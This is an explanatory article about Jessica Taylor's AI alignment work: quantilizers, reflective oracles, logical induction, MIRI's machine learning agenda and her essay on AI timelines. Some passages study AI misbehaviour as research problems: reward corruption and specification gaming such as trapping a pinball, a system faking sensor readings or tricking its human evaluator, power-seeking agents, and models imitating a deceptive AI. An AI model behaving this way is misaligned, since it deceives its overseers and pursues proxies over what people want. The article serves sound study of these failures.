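# Jessica Taylor on AI alignment: quantilizers, agent foundations and critiques of AI discourse

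## Background and quantilizers, a way to limit how hard an AI optimizes (2015–2016)

Jessica Taylor is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. She studied computer science at Stanford University, then took up alignment and became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied the theory of aligning advanced AI. She later left MIRI and became one of its public critics. She writes as jessicata on the forum LessWrong and on her own blog, Unstable Ontology.

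MIRI's researchers expected AI systems to become far more capable than people. They wanted a mathematical account of how such a system could reason and choose without doing damage its designers had not foreseen. A common starting model was the expected utility maximizer, which scores every outcome with a utility function and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score.

A maximizer can cause harm when its utility function leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of a workshop paper Taylor wrote on the problem, gives her example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function doesn't include the health of the market, so if the most profitable plan also causes a crash, the maximizer takes that plan. A weak system would probably never find such a plan, but a stronger one searches more widely, so the omission becomes more dangerous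 as the system improves.

One response is to write a better utility function. Taylor left the flawed function alone and changed how the agent chooses.

### Sampling from the top fraction

She published the idea online in September 2015 and presented the paper at a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. She called the new kind of agent a quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust to be fairly safe. The usual suggestion is the distribution of actions a human would take in the same position, which gives ordinary actions high probability and outlandish ones almost none. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to the point where their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.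 If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability that brings the sum to q counts.

Suppose γ assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to four trading plans, listed from lowest to highest expected profit. A 0.2-quantilizer keeps the last two and picks between them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A maximizer always picks the fourth. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies γ, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer limited to actions to which γ assigns nonzero probability.

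A quantilizer raises an action's probability only by dividing it by q, so its distribution Q satisfies Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. For any cost C that is never negative and that the utility function ignores, the quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)C(a) over all actions, which is at most the sum of γ(a)C(a)/q. Therefore E_Q[C] ≤ E_γ[C]/q. Designers can use this safety bound without knowing what C is, as long as they believe the base distribution γ rarely incurs it.

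If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous action. The chance is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. A maximizer with the same options would always choose a disastrous action if one scored highest.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under γ, and a strategy makes one action t times as likely as γ does. The whole cost might come from that action, which would make the strategy's expected cost t times k. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, a strategy must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. The strategy that gets the most utility within this limit gives the best action its maximum probability, then the next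 best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a quantilizer does. It can't use actions that γ never produces, because the average under γ places no limit on what they might cost.

In January 2016 Taylor reinterpreted the same mathematics using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. In this interpretation, the utility function is an estimate of the true one. Its error is small on average under γ, but an adversary may place that error anywhere. The best strategy against the adversary is a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if even the quantilizer cannot guarantee a positive result.

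### Where the guarantee runs out

A one-in-10,000 risk of disaster is tolerable once, but an agent that took it every hour could expect a disaster in a little over a year. More seriously, repeated choices can make an unlikely plan far more likely. If an agent makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1, each choice can multiply a probability by ten, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10^10 times likelier than under γ. The agent may then carry out a plan that no person would, even if a person might plausibly take each step. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

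The natural fix is to quantilize once, over complete policies, meaning rules for what to do in every situation. The factor 1/q then covers the whole run, but all the agent's steps must share it, and finding the top fraction of policies looks computationally hard. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked on the computation in 2018 using finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a limited number of states and collects a reward at each step. She replaced Taylor's unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. The resulting best policy needs no memory of earlier states, and if the agent discounts future reward at a constant rate, the policy need not change over time either. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that computes it in polynomial time, so quantilizing over many steps is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, her penalties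 add up step by step, so the method misses harm that comes only from a combination of steps, unless the state records those steps.

A quantilizer does not help if the base distribution γ is bad. The bound multiplies whatever risk γ already carries, so γ has to be very safe to begin with. γ also has to give good actions enough probability, because the bound limits the chance of choosing them just as it does for catastrophic ones. If one base action in a billion is a working cancer treatment, a 0.01-quantilizer finds one with probability at most one in ten million.

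*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considered the most obvious source of a suitable γ, a generative model trained on human behavior. One would prompt the model for what a good and capable person would do, sample N answers and keep the best. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so N corresponds to 1/q. Jermyn warned that the prompt might produce a person who only believes himself good. As N grows, the selected answers also come from less likely regions of the model, where it might be imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a human expert. The method is also inefficient, since a hundred samples provide fewer than seven bits of selection. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to about the extent that it is more powerful.

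A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of systems, not to make generative models safer. That is right about their purpose, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Taylor had proposed reducing the trade-off through "targeted impact", in which the designers require low impact only in a restricted domain. Jermyn could not see how the resulting algorithm differed from the ordinary one and asked for an explanation. Imitation has another problem, because a very accurate model of one person may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving nothing to select from.

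Even with a good γ, someone has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in agent foundations (mathematical research on agents that are part of the world they reason about), compares quantilizing to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random draw is very likely safe, even though no particular apple is known to be safe. But the survey offers no method for estimating the expected error or deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the strength of the guarantee depends on both.

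*Embedded Agency* also raises the concern that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Quantilizing is a version of satisficing, which means looking for a good enough action instead of the best one. MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda lists the same aim as mild optimization. An old objection to satisficers is that building a maximizer to do the work is often good enough. MIRI had answered that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under γ. Both points can be true, since MIRI's answer depends on γ. If γ describes human conduct, the answer assumes that people rarely build optimizers, but software engineers routinely do.

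A critic writing in 2021 went further and argued that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a maximizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits, which is between six and seven bits for q = 0.01. The critic argued that each can do about as well as the other. If a pseudorandom generator lists strategies drawn from the base distribution, one of the first few hundred will almost surely fall in the top hundredth, so a maximizer needs only enough bits to give that strategy's place on the list. Conversely, a strategy that takes few bits to write down makes up a fair share of all strategies, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q does at least as well as the limited maximizer. Since MIRI had already found restrictions on an AI's output unsatisfactory, the critic considered quantilizers a failure too.

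The equivalence compares how well the two agents score, but not how much unintended harm they cause. Its second half also assumes a base distribution γ in which short descriptions are common. If γ is based on human behavior, something no human would do has almost no probability, even if a short program can describe it. The argument does show that an easily specified γ that isn't based on human behavior would give little protection.

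In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) asked which ways of choosing lead an agent to stay alive and keep its options open under most goals. In their Pac-Man example, going left means death by ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes. Death is best in only two of them, so a maximizer survives under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli proved that an agent doesn't have to be a maximizer for this pattern to hold, as long as it is retargetable. In the simplest case, this means that whenever some goal leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, one fixed swap of the utilities redirects it to the larger set.

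Whether the theorem applies to a quantilizer depends on its base distribution, γ. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyzes the case in which γ is uniform over the available outcomes. If most of those outcomes require power, then most of γ consists of power-seeking, and Taylor's bound gives no useful protection. Taylor proposed using a γ under which seizing resources is rare. If the power-seeking outcomes have base probability p, the quantilizer reaches them with probability at most p/q. When p/q is below one half, no utility function can make power-seeking the likelier result, so the agent is not retargetable in the sense the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli exempt such agents, along with agents whose goals match human interests, and they are less concerned about agents that can be retargeted only over immediate actions rather than final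 outcomes. Their result is therefore consistent with Taylor's theorem, but it counts against the hope that choosing randomly among good options is safe whatever the options are.

### Corrupted rewards and human demonstrations

*Quantilization*, the LessWrong forum's reference page, describes a quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design anyone could build, but two early groups of experiments tried simplified versions.

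*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In a few states, the observed reward is high but the true reward is low, and an agent that maximizes observed reward goes to those states. The paper's quantilizing agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in it.

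Suppose at most m of n states are corrupt. The agent gets a true reward of at least the threshold δ unless it lands on a corrupt state, which becomes less likely as more states reach the threshold. Everitt and colleagues assumed that at least a share 1 − δ of all states reach it. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √(m/n), and the long-run regret, the average reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, a reward maximizer's regret can be close to 1.

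The proof applies only to an agent that can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues defined a broader quantilizing agent for the general case, but its bound can be weak because an agent that must travel between good states spends little time in any one of them. They also said the definition was impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

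They tested the simple agent on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a softmax variant that adds randomness to each move. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

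| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.45. The formula for the best threshold gives 0.8 on this grid, and with one goal tile that setting did worst of the three. The grid does not meet the theorem's conditions, since most tiles give a reward of only 0.1 and high rewards are scarce, so the poor result does not refute the theorem. It does suggest that the method depends heavily on having many good options.

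Taylor's bound assumes that anything missing from the utility function can only reduce true performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when it can also improve performance. Carey split true performance into an explicit reward that the designer wrote down and an implicit reward that the designer left out. Suppose human demonstrations include one action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another with a hidden harm of 1,000, each 1% of the time. These cancel on average, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a 0.01-quantilizer may keep only the harmful action and lose 1,000 every time.

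Carey proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit. If that limit is zero and the demonstrations have an average hidden loss of at most k, the guarantee is the quantilizer's expected explicit reward minus k/q. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either plain imitation or plain maximizing has the better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Requiring a limit on hidden benefits narrows the theorem considerably, because an AI with wide influence could plausibly do great unforeseen good as well as great unforeseen harm.

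For a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR 2019 conference, Carey then modified three standard test environments so that the explicit reward was a poor proxy for the true score. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right a car had moved, and the true score was how quickly it reached the goal. In Hopper, where a one-legged simulated robot learns to move, the proxy was forward lean, and the true score combined distance with time upright. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for collecting points indefinitely. People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, which was as low as 0.01.

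In all three environments, the reinforcement learning agents earned a high proxy reward but a low true score, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true for the reinforcement learning baselines in all three environments but for the imitation baseline only in Hopper.

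The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because the bumper penalty can only lower the score. Carey notes two differences between the theorem and the experiment that may matter here. The networks learn from a sample of human play rather than the full distribution, and they reproduce the selected play imperfectly. In Hopper, the method succeeded because the human demonstrations with the most forward lean were also the better runs, so a network that copied them had better examples to learn from.

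## Reflective oracles, logical induction and the machine learning agenda (2015–2017)

Whether an agent quantilizes or maximizes, it has to predict what its actions will do before it can rank them. Taylor's other theoretical work at MIRI concerned two situations in which prediction is hard even in principle. In the first, the agent must predict other agents that are also trying to predict it. In the second, the agent has all the facts it needs but hasn't had time to work out what follows from them.

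### Programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player A wins if the choices match, and player B wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's source code. If A is going to play heads, B can work that out and play tails. But A can work that out too and would then play tails, which contradicts the assumption that A plays heads. Every other starting assumption leads to the same kind of contradiction. If the programs try to predict each other by simulation, A simulates B simulating A, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

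A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not solve the problem. It lets a program predict ordinary programs, but not other programs that use the same device.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize and looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy if the others keep theirs. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. But this approach describes the players separately from the rest of the world, and Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent to treat its opponents as ordinary parts of its environment.

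Their solution is a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question names a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is no.
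- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

M's behavior can depend on the oracle's answers, so it isn't obvious that any oracle could follow these rules. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability x, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the third rule lets the oracle randomize.

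The general existence proof starts with a table of guesses that lists the oracle's chance of answering yes to each question and each program's chance of outputting 1. One can correct the table by applying the three rules to the oracle's answers and recomputing each program's chance from its next step. A reflective oracle corresponds to a table that needs no correction, and an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The proof works only if the oracle can randomize, because otherwise the correct answer would jump from no to yes as a program's probability passed p, and the theorem would not apply.

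An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that works out the result of each action and outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. On average, this probability exceeds one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The program can include other agents of the same kind, because each of them only needs to ask the oracle one question.

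In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads and let h be the probability that B plays heads. Heads is worth h to A and tails is worth 1 − h, so A's program outputs 1 with probability h. A therefore always plays heads if h is above one half and always plays tails if h is below one half. B does the reverse, playing heads when A favors tails. The only consistent result is that both play heads with probability one half, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

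Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The proof doesn't explain how separate agents would coordinate on an equilibrium, because it assumes they share an oracle that already determines one.

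### Learning how other agents behave

The agents in that proof can consult the oracle about one another's programs. An agent that learns from experience instead starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies its opponents might use, and updates it during play. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such Bayesian players, repeating a game forever, end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Their result requires each player's prior to give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

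That condition is hard to meet because the other players are also computing best responses to their own priors. The set of strategies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One set contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if one adds tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

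Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. Such a program can also compute a Bayesian player's weighted mixture of all possible environments and the best response to that mixture, so the players can be as powerful as the opponents they are trying to predict.

The earlier existence proof did not show how to construct an oracle, so Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm for constructing one. It lists all possible questions and, at stage k, proposes approximate answers to the first k. It runs the programs involved for k steps, checks the answers for contradictions and backtracks if it cannot extend them. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses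 that converge to the oracle's answers, though nobody running the program can tell how close the current guesses are.

Even with a grain of truth, players may never reach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. In one example from the paper, player A in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while player B always plays heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins the rest. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But under each player's prior, departing from its own routine very probably means zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else.

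Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making the agent explore. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even one they did not know at the start. Their strategies may still be poor for situations that never come up, since the players have no chance to learn about them.

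*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues including Leike and Taylor, expanded the 2016 paper. Its main theorem is that some limit-computable strategies work in every computable multiplayer game. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1 over time.

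This theorem restates the 2016 result for unknown games, with fuller proofs. The new mathematics mainly concerns the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which ordinary Bayesian players repeatedly play a game they know. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper had neither correctly formulated nor proved a solution for that case, and they provide one. They also drop the earlier paper's requirement that every player know the others are Bayesian.

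The result has to avoid an older impossibility argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. If a small random real number is added to each payoff in matching pennies, a player will almost never find heads and tails exactly equally good. A rational player will therefore not randomize, and an opponent who learns to predict that player can exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class of games does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two options exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it shows that the theorem depends heavily on the oracle, which has to adjust beliefs precisely enough to create exact ties.

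All the players must use the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for people. Different oracles can give different answers to the same circular questions, so players with different oracles might each have consistent beliefs that are incompatible with the others'. Wyeth and colleagues consider a single oracle more reasonable for one agent predicting itself. They also suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

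### Putting prices on unproved statements

Reflective oracles supply answers that no program could compute for itself, while logical induction concerns a reasoner that could compute the answer but hasn't yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), a MIRI paper with Taylor as one of its five authors, explains why standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a real reasoner can know what π is and still be unsure of the digit.

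The proposed solution treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's current price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow deductive process outputs theorems one after another. A trader is a rule that takes the prices and returns orders to buy and sell. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the work, calls a market a logical inductor if no trader computable in polynomial time exploits it. The time restriction prevents a trader from winning simply by doing enormous calculations.

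Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for large n, and no efficient method predicts these digits. A trader can sell a share, wait until someone computes the digit, and repeat with a later digit. About nine times in ten the digit is not a 7 and the trader keeps the 15 cents. Otherwise it pays out a dollar and loses 85 cents, so it gains about 5 cents per share on average. If it never risks more than a fixed budget plus its winnings, its losses stay limited while its gains keep growing. The logical induction criterion rules this out, so the price cannot stay at 15 cents. Traders can likewise profit by buying shares when the price is too low, which pushes it up, so the price approaches 10 cents.

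Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion. It simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose and sets prices so that their combined orders can gain almost nothing. Many other properties follow from the criterion:

- The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit.
- The reasoner learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, for example, the reasoner comes to expect this without running it on every input.
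- The reasoner learns what its own current probabilities are and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

The criterion relaxes the standard in an older argument for probability theory, which says that a rational person's beliefs should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. A logical inductor only has to resist bookmakers with limited computing power, and it can lose money to them for a while. This is a reasonable standard for a reasoner that has not finished thinking, but it gives little assurance about any particular question, because a logical inductor could misprice a famous conjecture for an extremely long time and still meet the criterion.

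Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to allocate more of it to the questions that merit it. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The logical induction criterion has been more useful as a definition of good reasoning than the algorithm has been as a program, and Taylor later used the criterion as a definition in an argument about values.

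### The machine learning agenda

Neither reflective oracles nor logical induction depended on how engineers build AI. By Taylor's account, she began to think around March 2016 that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. At about the same time, some other researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. After talking with colleagues, Taylor drew up a list of problems that became *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which she wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch.

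MIRI announced the agenda in July 2016 and planned to spend about half its research time on it. The other half would go to the existing agent foundations agenda. The new work was meant to help most if advanced AI arrived relatively soon and grew out of current machine learning. It covered eight topics:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: noticing when the training data do not settle how to classify something, and asking a person.
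- Robust human imitation: copying how people carry out complex tasks.
- Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways its overseer can accurately assess.
- Generalizable environmental goals: pursuing results in the world, not just favorable sensor readings.
- Conservative concepts: learning categories that leave out bizarre borderline cases.
- Impact measures: penalizing unnecessary side effects.
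- Mild optimization: achieving a goal well enough without pushing to extremes, as quantilizers try to do.
- Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues introduce ambiguity identification with a well-known parable. The US Army trains a neural network to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones, but the network learns to detect brightness because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under clouds. A better system would identify both "tank type" and "brightness" as fitting the data and request help with an American tank in sunshine.

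KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning does this by keeping every hypothesis that still fits the data. It classifies an example only when all of them agree and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, it makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions. But one of its hypotheses has to be correct, and the efficient versions known at the time worked only for simple sets of hypotheses. Neither condition was realistic for a highly capable system in the real world.

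The problem of environmental goals is harder to state mathematically. Suppose a system must put a sandwich in a room, and it learns whether it has succeeded from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. It could show the camera a printed picture, put a rock on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. Taylor and colleagues suggest giving the system an example state G that definitely contains a sandwich. The system would summarize each state S by a short list of features φ(S), chosen to predict what it will observe next. Its utility would be −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖², which is highest when the features match the example's. Moving the camera would expose the printed picture, so the fake should have different features from a real sandwich.

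The suggestion fails if the system connects its sensors to a virtual reality that imitates a real sandwich no matter what the system does next. Taylor and colleagues propose requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it could still look around and find no sandwich, so its features should be far from those of the example. If the features can only change slowly, they should still be far from the example's just after it enters. The patch is ingenious, but they had no proof that it works and said that it needed more formal and experimental study.

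### What happened to the agenda

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk on the agenda, still described these as problems its researchers were working on in February 2017. In a later personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is the agenda's abbreviation), Taylor wrote that she was officially its lead but had mostly done other things, including work on logical induction. She conceded that this made the official story somewhat misleading. Progress had been slow, and her most concrete work, on ambiguity identification, now looked to her like a dead end.

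She thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and possibly solvable, usually because an existing method was flawed and she had a vague sense that something better was possible. Researchers in agent foundations had started with stronger intuitions that solutions existed and a clearer idea of what would count as one. She cited reflective oracles and logical induction as examples of their progress. She wasn't sure that the problem of environmental goals had a recognizable mathematical statement. She had come to believe that the essential problems of AI safety were philosophically hard, and that formalizing current ideas would therefore fail because the ideas were confused.

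Her comparison is a little unfair to the machine learning agenda. The successes she cites are theorems about idealized reasoners, while the agenda aimed for methods that would work on systems resembling real ones. Taylor partly acknowledges this when she writes that the agenda addressed the whole alignment problem more directly. She also admits that she strongly prefers theory, and the problems turned out not to suit purely theoretical work. Her experience is therefore weaker evidence of what a more experimental group might have achieved.

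The work had stalled before Taylor left MIRI. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed her statement among MIRI's new research posts on June 16. In its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI announced that Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left, and that its research priorities had shifted somewhat to reflect these departures and the arrival of four new full-time researchers. In a fundraising appeal later that year, MIRI (2017) placed most of the agenda's problems under "robust delegation", or how an agent can safely hand tasks to another agent or to a successor. Taylor still recommended the paper to newcomers as a list of problems to think about, but she no longer wanted to organize her own research around any fixed agenda.

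## Criticism of AI timelines and of rationalist institutions (2018–2021)

MIRI's machine learning agenda was partly a bet that advanced AI might arrive soon. In her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", published two years after she left MIRI, Taylor argued that many people who expected this had been misled. AI timelines are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. A short timeline is an estimate that AGI will arrive soon.

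The essay opens with an unnamed AI organization whose staff hold that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years. They also hold that many of their reasons must stay secret because publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. When Taylor described this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie that nobody could disprove. Taylor thought he had immediately given the most likely explanation.

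### Why near dates might spread without being true

Outsiders can't check secret reasons, so Taylor asked what would lead people to announce near dates whether or not the evidence supported them. One answer is money, because a leader who wants a large budget has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if success is near. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within about ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project with a planned budget of around a billion euros, but the simulation did not exist by 2019.

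Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to reach AI through massively parallel computers running logic programs. The project fell far short, but fear of a Japanese lead had already helped American researchers argue for more funding. Taylor compared this with the "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles that American officials warned of in the late 1950s.

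She also argued that the field punishes people who say AGI is far off. AI researchers had ridiculed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus when he criticized their claims in the 1960s. Her more recent example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Marcus had quoted the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as saying that the method needed to be extended to reasoning and causality, and added that he had been making similar points since 2012. Other researchers answered him irritably on Twitter. Taylor noticed that they mostly didn't dispute the limitation, and that some treated it as common knowledge. She asked why so many non-experts expected AGI soon if experts knew that deep learning could not reason.

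The essay includes a list of things she was not saying:

- that deep learning isn't a major advance;
- that narrow AI won't change the world substantially within 20 years;
- that she is certain AGI won't arrive in that time;
- that AGI doesn't matter enormously in the long run;
- that no researcher could have private evidence of near AGI, though she thought this unlikely;
- that technical experts shouldn't judge the technical arguments on their merits;
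- that most people involved are consciously lying.

She thought motivated reasoning hid most of the deception from the people doing it. She also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found merit in the technical arguments for near-term AGI. Much of the essay's argument therefore depends on a technical judgment that it does not defend.

### The survey of tech executives

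To show that these pressures had large effects, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of tech executives expected AGI within ten years. The figure matches one from the public relations firm Edelman (2019), which surveyed 300 people in technology jobs and 1,000 American adults in summer 2018. Edelman defined "the singularity" for the executives as the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and asked when it would arrive, and nearly half said within five years.

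In its announcement, *Respondents See Benefits but Think AI Will Benefit the Wealthy* (2019), Edelman called these people "senior tech executives", but half were mid-level managers, such as directors and senior managers. Edelman had also excluded anyone slow to try new technology. Only 41% of the group picked neural networks as a form of AI, so the firm suggested that even their knowledge might be limited.

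AI researchers gave much later dates that same summer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent put even odds on AI being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. People at the conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines than the others. That might reflect the pressures Taylor described, or people who expect AGI soon may simply be more likely to attend such a conference.

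The executives were also less unusual than the 73% makes them seem. In a survey of the American public by GovAI (2019), a research center on AI governance, respondents put a 54% likelihood on high-level machine intelligence within ten years. The two numbers measure different things, since the 73% is a share of respondents and the 54% is a probability. But ordinary Americans also expected it soon, even though they had no AI project to fund. The survey is good evidence that many non-experts disagreed with AI researchers in 2018, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone had duped them.

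### The 2019 debate

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, made the most detailed objections on LessWrong. He did not want "lie" or "scam" to cover the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she had biases like everyone else, and he thought her essay made the same move throughout. In a follow-up post, "Against Lie Inflation", he argued that if biased reasoning counts as lying, then nearly everybody lies, and the word no longer distinguishes people who deceive on purpose.

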